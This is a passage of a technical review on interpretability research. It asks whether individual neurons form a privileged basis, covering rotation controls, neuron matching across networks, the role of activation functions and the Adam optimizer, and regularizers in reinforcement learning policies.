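The network is not retrained, and each rotation is applied to all the states. The participation ratio should be the same under every rotation, which is a useful check on the code. If the neuron axes were arbitrary, the neuron basis would outscore all $K$ rotations with probability $1/(K+1)$. So 999 rotations can support a claim at the 0.001 level, while 10 can support one only at about 0.09, unless we assume a shape for the distribution of scores.

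In the four-state example, the neuron basis scores 1 and random rotations average about 0.30. The Hadamard version scores 0, the lowest possible score. Its neurons are also unusual, because they lie as far as possible from the directions of the four states. So a score well below the random distribution is also evidence that the axes are not arbitrary, though it is not evidence that each quantity has its own neuron.

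de Varda and colleagues applied this control to readouts in language models. They standardized each coordinate, trained a linear model to predict a linguistic feature, and took the kurtosis of its weights as a measure of whether a few coordinates did most of the work. They then compared the result with 10 random rotations, using the mean plus 1.96 standard deviations as the cutoff. The readouts were sparser in the original axes in all 12 models. In a separate test they matched each feature to its single most correlated coordinate. The original axes beat random ones by 0.018 to 0.054 in correlation, depending on the kind of feature, but the best rotation again did far better, as it had between models. Without that upper reference, a highly significant result could easily pass for strong alignment.

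The feature-matching test seems well suited to reinforcement learning, because a simulator can supply the true position of the ball or the speed of the car. Researchers would choose the best neuron for each variable on some episodes and score it on others, because splitting individual states at random would put nearly identical moments from the same episode in both sets. The language study took the same precaution with its brain recordings, holding out whole passages instead of single sentences.

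### Why ReLU outputs always look special

The control has a serious problem when applied to ReLU outputs. These are never negative, but rotating them nearly always produces negative entries, so the control compares a code that a ReLU layer can produce with codes that it can't.

If 64 neurons receive independent inputs drawn from the same normal distribution centered on zero, the inputs favor no direction. After the ReLU, about half the outputs are zero and Hoyer sparsity averages about 0.49. Random rotations of those outputs average about 0.23, because each new coordinate mixes many neurons and is almost never exactly zero. The neuron basis therefore scores much higher than the random rotations because of the ReLU alone, even though the layer has learned nothing and no neuron represents anything.

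A fairer version rotates the inputs to the activation function, applies the ReLU, and then computes the measure. In the example this gives 0.49 for every rotation, so the neuron basis no longer stands out. Running the ordinary control on an untrained copy of the network also estimates how much the architecture alone contributes. I would give little weight to a rotation test on ReLU outputs that uses neither method.

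Tanh causes a related problem because it bounds each neuron's output, so strongly driven activity clusters near the faces of a cube aligned with the neurons. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) avoids this in its main experiments by recording from a layer with no activation function before it, where any unevenness must come from the learned weights. An analyst of an ordinary tanh policy can largely avoid the problem by recording the inputs to tanh.

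A retraining test like the one by Godfrey and colleagues doesn't use sparsity scores. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) ran one on an image classifier in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, and found that rotating the frozen layers reduced accuracy about as much as giving them random weights. This is strong evidence that the axes matter to the computation, but it doesn't show that individual neurons represent recognizable quantities.

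### Sweeping a spotlight between neuron axes

Bird's method shows where a layer's activity points, whereas sparsity scores reduce that activity to one number. The method scales each state's activity to length 1, which keeps only the direction. It then turns a cone of fixed width, the "spotlight", and counts how many states fall inside it at each position.

The procedure begins with two axes of the basis under test, say those of neurons $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The center of the spotlight starts on the first axis and turns through a full circle in the plane of the two. At angle $\theta$ it points along $b(\theta)=\cos\theta\,e_\alpha+\sin\theta\,e_\beta$, where $e_\alpha$ and $e_\beta$ are the axes, and the method records

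$$f(\theta)=\text{the fraction of states with }\hat h\cdot b(\theta)\ge\epsilon.$$

Here $\hat h$ is the scaled activity, and $\epsilon$ sets the width of the cone, with a value of 0.9 including everything within about 26 degrees of the center. The analyst repeats the sweep for other pairs of axes (64 neurons have 2,016 pairs) and plots the individual curves along with their average. Activity that clusters around neurons produces peaks at some or all of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and activity that avoids the neurons can produce peaks halfway between these angles. Bird also runs the procedure on the axes themselves, which gives a reference curve for perfect clustering, and repeats it with random axes and with the untrained network. The procedure was built for training experiments that vary the activation function.

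For the four-state code and $\epsilon=0.9$, a sweep from neuron 1 to neuron 2 gives a quarter of the states at 0 degrees, none at 45, and a quarter at 90. For the Hadamard version it gives zero at every angle, because each state shares its activity equally among four neurons and isn't close to any plane through two of them. A flat curve at zero could therefore mean either that the activity is spread evenly in all directions or that it is concentrated in a few directions that each mix many neurons.

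A wide cone can make a code that is perfectly aligned with the neurons look as if it avoids them. With $\epsilon=0.6$, the cone reaches 53 degrees from its center, so when it is centered 45 degrees from two neuron axes, it contains both axes. The curve for the aligned code then peaks halfway between the neurons. The reference curve shifts in the same way, so comparing the measured curve with it prevents the mistake.

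Bird adds a signed version to look for single neurons that track a concept. This version subtracts the states in the opposite cone, and Bird runs it separately for each category of input. For a policy, the categories might be "ball approaching" and "ball receding".

### Matching neurons across separately trained networks

If neurons are natural units, two networks trained from different random starting weights might be expected to develop similar ones. de Varda and colleagues call this convergence and distinguish it from content, which is whether an axis tracks something a person can name. A neuron could appear in both networks without being interpretable, or be interpretable but appear in only one of them.

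Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, provide a standard way to measure convergence, often called SoftMatch. Both networks process the same states. For each neuron we subtract its average over those states and scale its column of the table to length 1, so that the product $x_i^\top y_j$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ of the first network and neuron $j$ of the second. The score is

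$$s(X,Y)=\max_P\sum_{i,j}P_{ij}\,x_i^\top y_j,$$

where $P$ says how much of each neuron to match with each other neuron. When the layers have the same width, the best $P$ pairs the neurons off one to one, and the score is the average correlation of the pairs. When they have $N_x$ and $N_y$ neurons, each neuron in the first layer has a share of $1/N_x$ to give out, each neuron in the second must receive $1/N_y$, and shares can be split. The ordinary Procrustes comparison looks for the best rotation between the networks instead, so it can't tell whether their neurons match.

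A simpler score pairs each neuron in one network with its most similar neuron in the other, even if several neurons share the same partner. This inflates similarity to wide layers. Khosla and Williams give an example in which networks $X$ and $Y$ have three neurons each and nothing in common, while $Z$ has all six. Both $X$ and $Y$ match $Z$ perfectly under the simpler score, but each gets only 0.5 under SoftMatch.

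Matching also needs a rotation control, since two networks with similar geometry will have somewhat correlated neurons even if their axes are arbitrary. Khosla and Williams gradually rotated one network's activity, from no rotation to a fully random one. Among image classifiers, the match fell steadily as the rotation grew, even between networks with different architectures or training images. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports consistent axes between artificial networks and brain systems that handle the same sense, and finds that the preferred axes need fewer active neurons.

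Brown and colleagues matched neurons one to one between image classifiers and found that, in all but the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. Making the networks wider barely changed how well trained pairs matched. Untrained networks probably match well because a wide layer of random neurons contains a close match for almost any neuron drawn at random in the same way. Training then makes the neurons more varied.

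The two findings are compatible because they use different baselines. Trained neurons match better than random mixtures of trained neurons, but no better than untrained neurons match each other. A raw matching score is therefore poor evidence that training produced shared units. The gap between matching scores on the original and rotated axes is more informative if we also measure it before training. De Varda's group did this for pairs of Pythia language models, whose training checkpoints are public. The gap averaged 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after training.

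For policies, I would change the matching to use absolute correlations, because a tanh neuron and its sign-flipped copy perform the same function. I would also take the states from both agents, because policies trained only on their own states may respond differently to each other's.

### Telling relabeled neurons from rotated ones

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, concludes that separately trained copies of Pythia represent their activity in coordinates that differ by an essentially uniform random rotation. McCann compared nine copies of a small model with 512 coordinates in its residual stream, using Procrustes to find the rotation $R$ that best maps one copy's activity onto another's. The main evidence is that the distance between $R$ and the identity matrix averaged 31.99, close to the $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32.00$ that theory predicts for a random rotation.

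This number can't distinguish a rotation from a relabeling. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two matrices' entries, and for any rotation or permutation of $d$ coordinates it satisfies

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2=2d-2\,\text{tr}(R),$$

where $\text{tr}(R)$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a random rotation that sum is close to zero. For a random permutation it counts the neurons that happen to keep their old number, which is one on average at any width. The typical distances for 512 coordinates are thus 32.00 and 31.97, and the middle 80 percent of McCann's values run from 31.94 to 32.03. If the permutation may also flip signs at random, even the tiny difference in averages disappears. Two networks with identical neurons in a different order would produce the same headline number.

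McCann also compared the eigenvalues of $R$, which describe the angles through which it turns different planes, with those of random rotations, and found no detectable difference ($p\approx1.000$). This doesn't settle the matter either, because the test would also miss a typical random permutation. A permutation consists of cycles, and a cycle of length $\ell$ contributes $\ell$ evenly spaced angles. A random permutation of 512 coordinates has about seven cycles, so its angles depart from an even spread by at most about 0.013 on the scale the test uses. With 512 values, the test can detect only departures of roughly 0.06 or more.

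A third measurement does separate the two explanations. McCann searched for the permutation closest to $R$, and the distance fell only to 29.6. If the copies differed only by relabeling, it would have fallen to zero, and even with half the signs flipped it would have been at most about 22.6. At a distance of 29.6, the matched entries of $R$ average only 0.14, compared with 1 for a pure relabeling. Finding the closest permutation to a random rotation gives about the same average. This test, rather than the headline one, therefore supports the paper's conclusion that these coordinates are heavily rotated.

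The paper's practical tests check whether a rotation helps, but they can't show whether that rotation does more than relabel neurons. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy failed on another, doing worse than a constant guess at most layers, and worked again once McCann applied $R$. Relabeled neurons would cause the same failure, and Procrustes would repair it just as well. Applying $R$ raised the correlation between the autoencoder features' firing patterns in the two copies from at most 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, so a rotation doesn't account for all the differences between the copies.

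Calling the rotation uniformly random is probably a little too strong, because de Varda and colleagues found a small but consistent preference for the original axes in the same model family. The permutation distance could miss such a preference. If ten of the 512 coordinates matched perfectly, the distance would drop only from 29.6 to about 29.3, and noticing that drop would require a precise figure for random rotations.

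None of this carries over to the hidden layers of a typical policy. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so by the symmetry argument we would expect a nearly random rotation between copies. For two ReLU or tanh policies, one could fit both the best relabeling of neurons (with rescaling for ReLU or sign flips for tanh) and the best unrestricted linear map on some shared states, then compare their errors on other states. If the relabeling's error is nearly as low as the linear map's, the policies share neurons. If it is much higher, they share at most a space of activity, and a neuron studied in one may have no counterpart in the other.

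## Training experiments that change the activation function or the optimizer

Measurements on a trained network can show that its activity lines up with its neurons, but not why. In an ordinary network, the two main suspected causes are the activation function and the optimizer, and researchers have tested each by changing it and training again. All of these experiments used image or language models rather than reinforcement learning agents, whose policies differ from these models in ways that could change the result.

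### Moving the axes of tanh

Ordinary tanh acts on each neuron separately. Bird's spotlight experiments used a version that acts along other directions. If $b_1,\dots,b_n$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the function is

$$s(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tanh(x\cdot b_i)\,b_i.$$

This is ordinary tanh when the $b_i$ are the neuron axes. Otherwise, each $b_i$ mixes many neurons, and tanh acts on those mixtures instead of on individual neurons. If tanh causes networks to align with neurons, their activity should align with the $b_i$ when the two differ. The activity should stay aligned with the neurons if the cause is unrelated to the activation function.

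Bird trained autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it, on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small color photographs (CIFAR). Bird measured the compressed layer, which had 10 to 24 neurons. To remove the other likely sources of preferred axes, Bird used gradient descent with momentum, normally distributed starting weights, and no regularization or normalization. The autoencoders also had no classifier output layer, where people assign each output to a class.

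The activity followed the moved axes. In a digit network with 24 neurons, the spotlight curves were close to zero before training and afterwards rose and fell with the reference curve for perfect clustering around the $b_i$. In some planes the spotlight contained around 90 percent of the images at its peak, and in many others almost none, so the network used some axes far more than others. In a 10-neuron network, Bird swept the spotlight along the tanh axes, the neuron axes and a set of random axes, and only the tanh axes gave a clear signal.

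Part of this result follows from algebra. If $B$ is the matrix whose columns are the $b_i$, the moved function is $B\tanh(B^\top x)$, and the neighboring weight matrices can absorb both copies of $B$. Since Bird's optimizer and starting weights treat all rotations alike, training with the moved tanh is equivalent to training an ordinary tanh network and describing its activity in rotated coordinates. So if ordinary tanh networks align with their neurons, these networks had to align with the $b_i$. Only an experiment could show whether training produces the clusters at all, and here it did so without any contribution from the optimizer or the output layer.

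The clusters don't always form on the special axes. Bird also tried a tanh-like function with evenly spaced directions, one more than the number of neurons. The clusters formed away from those directions in the smaller networks and around them in the larger ones. With many more directions than neurons, the clusters aligned with the directions in some networks and anti-aligned in others.

The evidence that these axes carry meaning is much weaker. In a larger network that processes photographs, one axis separated ships and airplanes from frogs and horses, which Bird interprets as detecting water or sky as opposed to woodland. Several other axes responded almost identically. But Bird chose the geometric planes by hand and used judgment to name the concepts, and some axes showed no such pattern.

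### Removing the preferred axes

In a second set of experiments, Bird compared ordinary tanh with the rotation-symmetric version described earlier, which applies tanh to the length of the activity vector and keeps its direction. The two functions give the same output when only one neuron has nonzero activity and differ when more than one does.

The main comparison trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the symmetric version on photographs, each with 18 neurons in the compressed layer, for up to 125 epochs. With ordinary tanh, the activity collapsed into narrow beams, many of them along neuron axes or halfway between two. With the symmetric version, it stayed spread out, with no consistent relation to the neurons. For each pair of neurons, Bird counted the images whose activity lay close to the plane containing the pair's two axes. During training, the total over all pairs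 typically rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 with ordinary tanh, but stayed near 2,000 with the symmetric version.

The larger figure is less dramatic than it looks, because an image whose activity lies along one neuron's axis is close to all 17 planes containing that axis and is counted 17 times. The 200,000 points could come from as few as 12,000 of the 50,000 training images. That is still a large change, but it doesn't establish Bird's suggestion that most images ended up in the beams.

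Tanh came only after the compressed layer, so it must have shaped the activity there indirectly, through training, by making some arrangements of the earlier weights more useful to later layers. In a deeper version of the network, some beams began at odd angles, then drifted and merged along the neuron axes. Bird found the same contrast with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Leaky ReLU never levels off as tanh does, so saturation can't be the general explanation.

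A beam need not correspond to a single neuron. Activity halfway between two neurons' axes drives both equally, so neither neuron's activation is enough to identify it. Some of the deeper networks with the symmetric activation function also formed clusters, at angles unrelated to the neurons, and Bird attributes these to the task. Preliminary results linked the clustering under ordinary activation functions to higher reconstruction error. If that holds up, some alignment is a side effect of the activation function and makes the network slightly worse at reconstruction.

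### Why Adam depends on the coordinate system

Bird avoided Adam because it treats every weight separately. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of the gradient $g$ from the weights. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of its square. Leaving out a correction that matters only early in training, each step is

$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)g,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)g^2,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon}.$$

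Here $\theta$ is the weight, $\eta$ sets the step size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Common settings are $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, so $v$ changes much more slowly than $m$.

Suppose a network has two weights whose gradient has been steady at $(4,1)$, and the learning rate is $\eta=1$. Gradient descent subtracts $(4,1)$ from the weights, while Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size and so subtracts $(1,1)$.

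The same two weights can be described in axes turned by 45 degrees, using the formula from the driving example. The gradient becomes about $(2.12,3.54)$. Gradient descent subtracts this gradient, and turning the step back to the original axes gives $(4,1)$ again. Adam subtracts $(1,1)$ in the turned coordinates, which turns back into about $(1.41,0)$. Adam therefore changes only the first weight, whereas it changed both equally when run in the original coordinates, even though the loss and the starting point are the same.

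In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained small ReLU networks to separate two classes of points in a plane. On the original data, gradient descent learned a straight boundary, while Adam learned a bent one that was closer to the ideal. When they rotated the data by less than 6 degrees, Adam learned a straight boundary that was worse than gradient descent's. Rotating the inputs has this effect because it also rotates the coordinates of the first layer's weights. For an agent that observes positions, the choice of axes for those positions could in principle change what Adam learns.

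Transformers show a similar dependence. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Adam trained them less well after random rotations of their weights, and the loss of performance grew as the rotations mixed larger sets of weights. (The narrowest kind, which the paper calls output-wise, did no harm.)

Adam's update formula depends on the choice of coordinates, but it doesn't by itself imply that Adam pulls quantities onto single neurons. If a steady gradient of length 1 falls on a single weight, Adam takes a step of length $\eta$. If a gradient of the same length is spread evenly over 100 weights, Adam moves each of them by $\eta$, which makes a step of length $10\eta$. So in this simple case Adam moves faster along mixtures. Experiments are needed to find out which codes Adam favors.

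### The search for the cause of outlier coordinates

Most of those experiments concern the residual stream of language models. Tim Dettmers found that a few coordinates in large transformers reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they computed the kurtosis across the coordinates of the residual stream, rather than across inputs for one neuron. If features lie along random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher in the trained model, and randomly rotating the model's activity lowered it to almost exactly 3.

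The researchers first suspected layer normalization, which depends slightly on the coordinates, but the outliers remained when they replaced it with a version that works the same in every rotated coordinate system. They also considered rounding error, since computers store numbers with limited precision. But rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss, so the model didn't need its original coordinates to work well.

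In their most informative experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers that read from and write to it. The model performed as well as an ordinary one. The residual stream no longer had outliers, but they appeared in the coordinates the layers used for computation. When every layer had a different rotation, the outliers nearly disappeared there too. The outliers therefore follow the coordinates in which the network stores its weights, provided that the layers share those coordinates. Adam rescales updates in the same coordinates, which made it the main suspected cause, but they did not train a model without it.

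Caples and Neuhaus made that comparison in 2024, in work that de Varda and colleagues cite for the link to Adam. They trained the same 12-million-parameter model on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above 3, the value for a normal distribution. With SGD, it stayed near 3 throughout. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so worse training doesn't explain the difference in outliers.

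Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to models with 130 million parameters in *From Attention to Activation* and introduced an optimizer, OrthoAdam. It applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates that step back. This keeps the advantages of Adam's rescaling but applies it along axes unrelated to the network's own. Perplexity in the table measures prediction error, so lower is better.

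| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp, which uses $v$ but not $m$ | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, trained 8 times longer | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, trained 8 times longer | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers with almost no loss of accuracy, which is strong evidence that the axes Adam uses contribute to them. However, all five models in the table also had two changes to the architecture. One lets an attention head attend to nothing, and the other gives normalization a single learned scale instead of one per coordinate. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam but restored ordinary attention, the kurtosis went back up to 323. Restoring a separate scale for each coordinate gave 381, and using standard layer normalization gave 188.

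The effect of restoring ordinary attention also depended on the architecture. In longer runs with a GPT-2 model, the outliers returned mostly at the first token, where the kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 elsewhere. In a Llama-style model of the same size, OrthoAdam with ordinary attention made no difference, and the kurtosis away from the first token stayed at 170.

These results show a weakness in the earlier process of elimination, in which Elhage and colleagues removed layer normalization's dependence on the coordinates while still training with Adam. If that dependence and Adam can each produce outliers on their own, removing them one at a time would leave outliers in both cases, and neither would look like a cause. Adam is clearly a major cause, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the only one.

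### Why an outlier coordinate need not mean anything

Removing outliers is different from removing meaningful neurons. Suppose one of 512 coordinates always equals 100 and the others are independent normal variables with a standard deviation of 1. The kurtosis across coordinates is then about 460, but only the other 511 coordinates can carry information about the input, and they have no preferred axes. Kaul and colleagues hypothesize that real outliers are artifacts of the optimizer, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input text.

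Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 doesn't rule out special axes, because a layer could store one quantity per coordinate and still have a kurtosis of 3 if those quantities happened to be normally distributed.

Testing whether coordinates are meaningful requires comparing them with something outside the model. De Varda and colleagues made this comparison, excluding the first token and some final tokens because very large activations on those tokens inflated the results. The weak preference for the original axes described earlier remained after this exclusion. In separately trained copies of the Pythia models, the preference grew mostly after roughly 30,000 of 143,000 training steps.

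They suggest that Adam might cause this preference as well. Adam separately rescales the weights that carry each feedforward neuron's output into the residual stream. If a coordinate gets most of its input from a few neurons, it could respond to the same things they do. But they didn't test this by training models with different optimizers. The SGD and OrthoAdam experiments explain much about the outliers, but don't show whether Adam also produces the weak alignment with meaningful features.

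### Does sharing axes improve performance?

Even if the activation function and the optimizer create preferred axes, a network might perform equally well with others. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 180 image classifiers, using two convolutional architectures and CIFAR-10. An extra term in the training objective rewarded a network for either matching or avoiding a reference network's neurons at one layer, as measured by SoftMatch. After 20 epochs, networks trained to match the reference neurons were more accurate than those trained to avoid them at every layer tested ($p<10^{-4}$ each time), and the gap was wider in deeper layers.

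Srivastava and colleagues take this as evidence that preferred axes help performance when activation functions break the rotational symmetry. The comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. The SoftMatch score depends on both the information a layer contains and how that information lines up with neurons, so a network can lower its score by discarding useful information that the reference has. Networks trained to match the reference are also guided toward a solution that already works. Without a third group trained on the task alone, it's hard to tell whether matching the reference helps performance, avoiding it hurts performance, or both.

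A better control would train one group to match the reference network and another to match a randomly rotated copy of it. Both targets would contain the same information in the same geometry, so any difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes. If Bird's preliminary link between clustering and reconstruction error is real, the result may also depend on the task, since sharp distinctions that help with classification are unnecessary for reconstruction.

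### What carries over to policies

No published comparison of activation functions or optimizers in policy networks appears to have measured alignment with neurons. The closest work measures other properties. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) compares tanh and ReLU in reinforcement learning by counting neurons that have stopped responding and by measuring effective rank. Effective rank doesn't change under rotation, and a count of unresponsive neurons doesn't show what the others represent. *Where Did My Optimum Go?* (2019) compares how well a wide range of optimizers train policies when the target keeps changing.

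The finding about activation functions seems the most likely to carry over to policies. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes that tanh and ReLU are both common in policies, and both functions treat the axes of individual neurons differently from directions that mix neurons. In the leaky ReLU and tanh experiments, this difference was enough to organize activity around the neurons without any labels. The strength of the effect is much harder to predict. Bird's autoencoders compressed hundreds of pixel values into at most 24 neurons, while many robot policies expand a short list of joint angles into 64 or more. A policy with spare neurons may have less need to use its activation functions in the same way, and the earlier calculation showed that a tanh policy whose inputs vary little could keep a code that is rotated away from the neuron axes.

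The Adam results carry over less directly. PPO's original experiments used Adam, as do many later agents, but in a hidden layer with tanh or ReLU, the activation function already favors the individual neurons. Adam's rescaling is tied to the same coordinates, so an ordinary training run can't separate the two effects. The language-model evidence is more relevant to the residual stream of a transformer policy such as Leela's. Before treating an unusual coordinate among the stream's 768 as a chess concept, researchers should check which optimizer trained the network and whether the coordinate varies with the board position.

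Adam also works under different conditions in reinforcement learning because, as *Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations* (2026) explains, the data, the learning targets and the loss landscape keep changing as the agent updates its policy. For example, the gradient of one weight might be steady for a long time and then suddenly become ten times larger, perhaps because the agent has reached a new part of a game. With the common settings, $m$ adjusts within a few dozen updates, but $v$ takes thousands. As a result, the weight's steps grow to about 5.2 times their usual size after 17 updates and are still 1.4 times that size after 700. Weights whose gradients didn't jump don't get this increase.

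The size of these bursts depends on the coordinates, because a change concentrated on a few weights in one basis could be spread over many in another. A policy might therefore depend on Adam's axes in ways that a language model trained on a fixed dataset doesn't. The calculation doesn't show whether this would increase or reduce the alignment of the policy's code, and real gradients are far noisier than those in the example.

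Optimizers might also stop creating preferred axes as practice changes. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) describes Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices that rescales the gradient matrix along its singular directions instead of weight by weight. In the idealized calculation, rotating a layer's axes rotates Muon's step in the same way. People usually pair Muon with Adam for biases and other parameters that aren't matrices, so some dependence on the neuron axes could remain.

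Small policies would allow a much cleaner experiment than language models do. A researcher could give a 64-unit policy Bird's moved tanh while Adam still works in the coordinates of the stored weights, so that the activation function and the optimizer favor different axes. If activity aligned with the tanh axes in agents trained from many random starts, the activation function would be the stronger influence. If it aligned with the neurons instead, Adam would be the more likely cause, and training the same policy with OrthoAdam should then remove the preference. As in any comparison of tanh policies, the measurements should use the inputs to tanh on a common set of states.

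## Regularizers, inactive neurons and frozen features in reinforcement learning

Besides choosing the activation function and the optimizer, researchers can add a regularizer, a penalty or source of noise that favors some codes over others. A regularizer can push quantities toward single neurons only if its effect on the loss changes when the layer's axes are rotated. The effect of several common regularizers does change, though not always in the expected direction.

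### Which penalties depend on the axes

Suppose two neurons store one quantity of size 1. The aligned code is $(1,0)$, and turning it by 45 degrees gives about $(0.71,0.71)$.

| Regularizer | Cost of $(1,0)$ | Cost after the turn |
|---|---|---|
| L1, the sum of absolute values | 1 | 1.41 |
| L2, the sum of squares | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout, as average squared error of the readout | 1 | 0.5 |

An L1 penalty on activations is larger when a feature is rotated to spread across several neurons than when a single neuron represents it. In a layer of 64 neurons, an activation vector of length 1 has an L1 norm of 1 if only one neuron is active and 8 if the activation is spread evenly over all of them. An L2 penalty is the same in both cases because rotation doesn't change the vector's length.

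Dropout switches neurons off at random during training. In the table, each neuron is off half the time, and its output is doubled otherwise. The aligned readout is then always 0 or 2 instead of the correct value of 1, while the spread-out readout is correct half the time. So dropout's effect depends on the axes, but it favors spreading a quantity across neurons. When two neurons must hold two quantities, as in the driving example, the plain and rotated codes have the same total error. So for a linear readout, dropout favors using spare neurons but doesn't favor either code.

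The L1 result also depends on the second quantity being absent, as it is in $(1,0)$. If both quantities equal 1, the L1 penalty is 2 for the plain code $(1,1)$ and 1.41 for the rotated code $(0,1.41)$. If both vary uniformly and independently between −1 and 1, the average penalty is 1 for the plain code and 0.94 for the rotated one. L1 favors one neuron per quantity when the quantities are usually close to zero, but it can favor mixtures when they aren't.

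An L1 penalty on weights favors different codes in a layer depending on the layers next to it. Suppose a linear network with two hidden neurons takes in distance and speed and must output both unchanged. If each hidden neuron carries one variable, the network needs four weights of 1, for a total penalty of 4. If the neurons instead carry the difference and the sum, each divided by $\sqrt2$, it needs eight weights of magnitude 0.71, for a penalty of 5.66. But if the outputs should be that scaled difference and sum, both codes have a penalty of 4.83. In a policy, the L1 penalty pulls the hidden layers toward the observation variables on one side and the actions on the other.

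L2 can also favor the neuron axes when activations can't be negative. Suppose $a$ and $b$ vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 1. The plain code has an average sum of squares of 0.67. In the rotated code, $(a-b)/\sqrt2$ can fall to −0.71, so a ReLU neuron needs a bias of 0.71 to represent its full range, which raises the average to 1.17.

*Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) develops a theory of this effect. In its simulations, nonnegative activations combined with an L2 penalty on activity or weights made individual neurons selective for single task factors. Networks without these constraints learned mixed codes, and sparsity constraints alone didn't separate the factors, which fits the calculation for L1 above. The simulations didn't use reinforcement learning agents. The theory also concerns independent factors, but distance and speed depend on each other when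 a driving agent slows down near other cars. A tanh policy also lacks the nonnegativity that the effect requires.

### A penalty that separated X from Y

The clearest test of an axis-dependent penalty on a policy is in *Induced Modularity and Community Detection for Functionally Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* by Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025). They used PPO to train agents in Minigrid, a collection of simple grid worlds. The agent had to reach a goal on a 4-by-4 grid while avoiding three randomly moving balls. It observed the horizontal (X) and vertical (Y) positions of the goal and balls relative to itself, and could move left, right, up or down. The policy had two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

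Soligo and colleagues gave every neuron a position in a plane and charged each weight for its length as well as its size:

$$L=\lambda\sum_{i,j}d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|,$$

where the sum runs over all connections, $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two neurons and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all distances were equal, this would be ordinary L1. At regular intervals, the training procedure also took the ten most strongly connected neurons in each hidden layer and swapped their positions with others whenever that lowered the total.

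As $\lambda$ rose, the network split into two modules, one connecting the X positions to left and right and the other connecting the Y positions to up and down, although the first set of weights still mixed the two. A standard modularity score, which measures how much connection weight lies within groups compared with chance, rose from 0.12 to about 0.53. The agents' return fell by 13.7 percent when modules first appeared and by 20.6 percent on average when they appeared consistently.

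The distance penalty with swaps produced modules that looked clearer than those from the distance penalty alone or from plain L1, with or without swaps. But Soligo and colleagues compared these versions using drawings of the networks. The order of the neurons affects how separate two groups look, so an L1 network could contain modules that aren't visible in its drawing.

To test what the modules do, they set every weight and bias in one module to −5. Disabling one module eliminated left and right moves, and disabling the other eliminated up and down moves. The method itself probably explains part of this result. If a module includes its own action outputs, as the drawings suggest, strongly negative biases suppress those actions whatever the hidden neurons compute.

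They also report that the share of moves ending in a collision didn't rise (it was about 9 percent before the change and 8 percent after), and conclude that the remaining module still chose good moves. But the average return, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, fell from 0.69 to 0.15 or 0.18. Almost no episode reaches the time limit at these collision rates, so collisions ended about 31 percent of episodes before the change and 82 to 85 percent after it. A comparison with random moves along the remaining axis would show how much skill was left.

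The experiment is good evidence that a penalty can make groups of neurons natural units in a policy. It's weaker evidence about single neurons, because rotating the neurons within the X module would mix X quantities only with one another and leave the two modules separate.

### Sparse weights don't make clear neurons

Researchers more often make policies sparse to improve training. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed a random set of weights before training and never restored them. On difficult simulated tasks such as making a dog run, sparse networks with 109 million parameters, counting the removed weights, scored up to 40 percent higher than dense networks of the same size. Removing too many weights made networks with 4.5 million parameters perform worse.

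Removing weights breaks the rotation symmetry, because rotating a layer's axes would require nonzero weights where the network has none. The neurons therefore become a privileged basis in the architectural sense. But the missing weights are chosen at random, without regard to the task, and a neuron that loses 90 percent of its 512 inputs can still mix the other 51 or so. Ma and colleagues also found benefits mainly in the critic (the value network), while the policy networks deteriorated little even when dense.

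Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, gradually removed small weights or rewired sparse networks during training. Their multi-task agents had fewer inactive neurons and often scored higher, though the gains depended on the architecture. They describe this as a correlation and don't claim that the change in neuron activity raised the scores. Neither study tests whether a neuron's activity follows a recognizable quantity.

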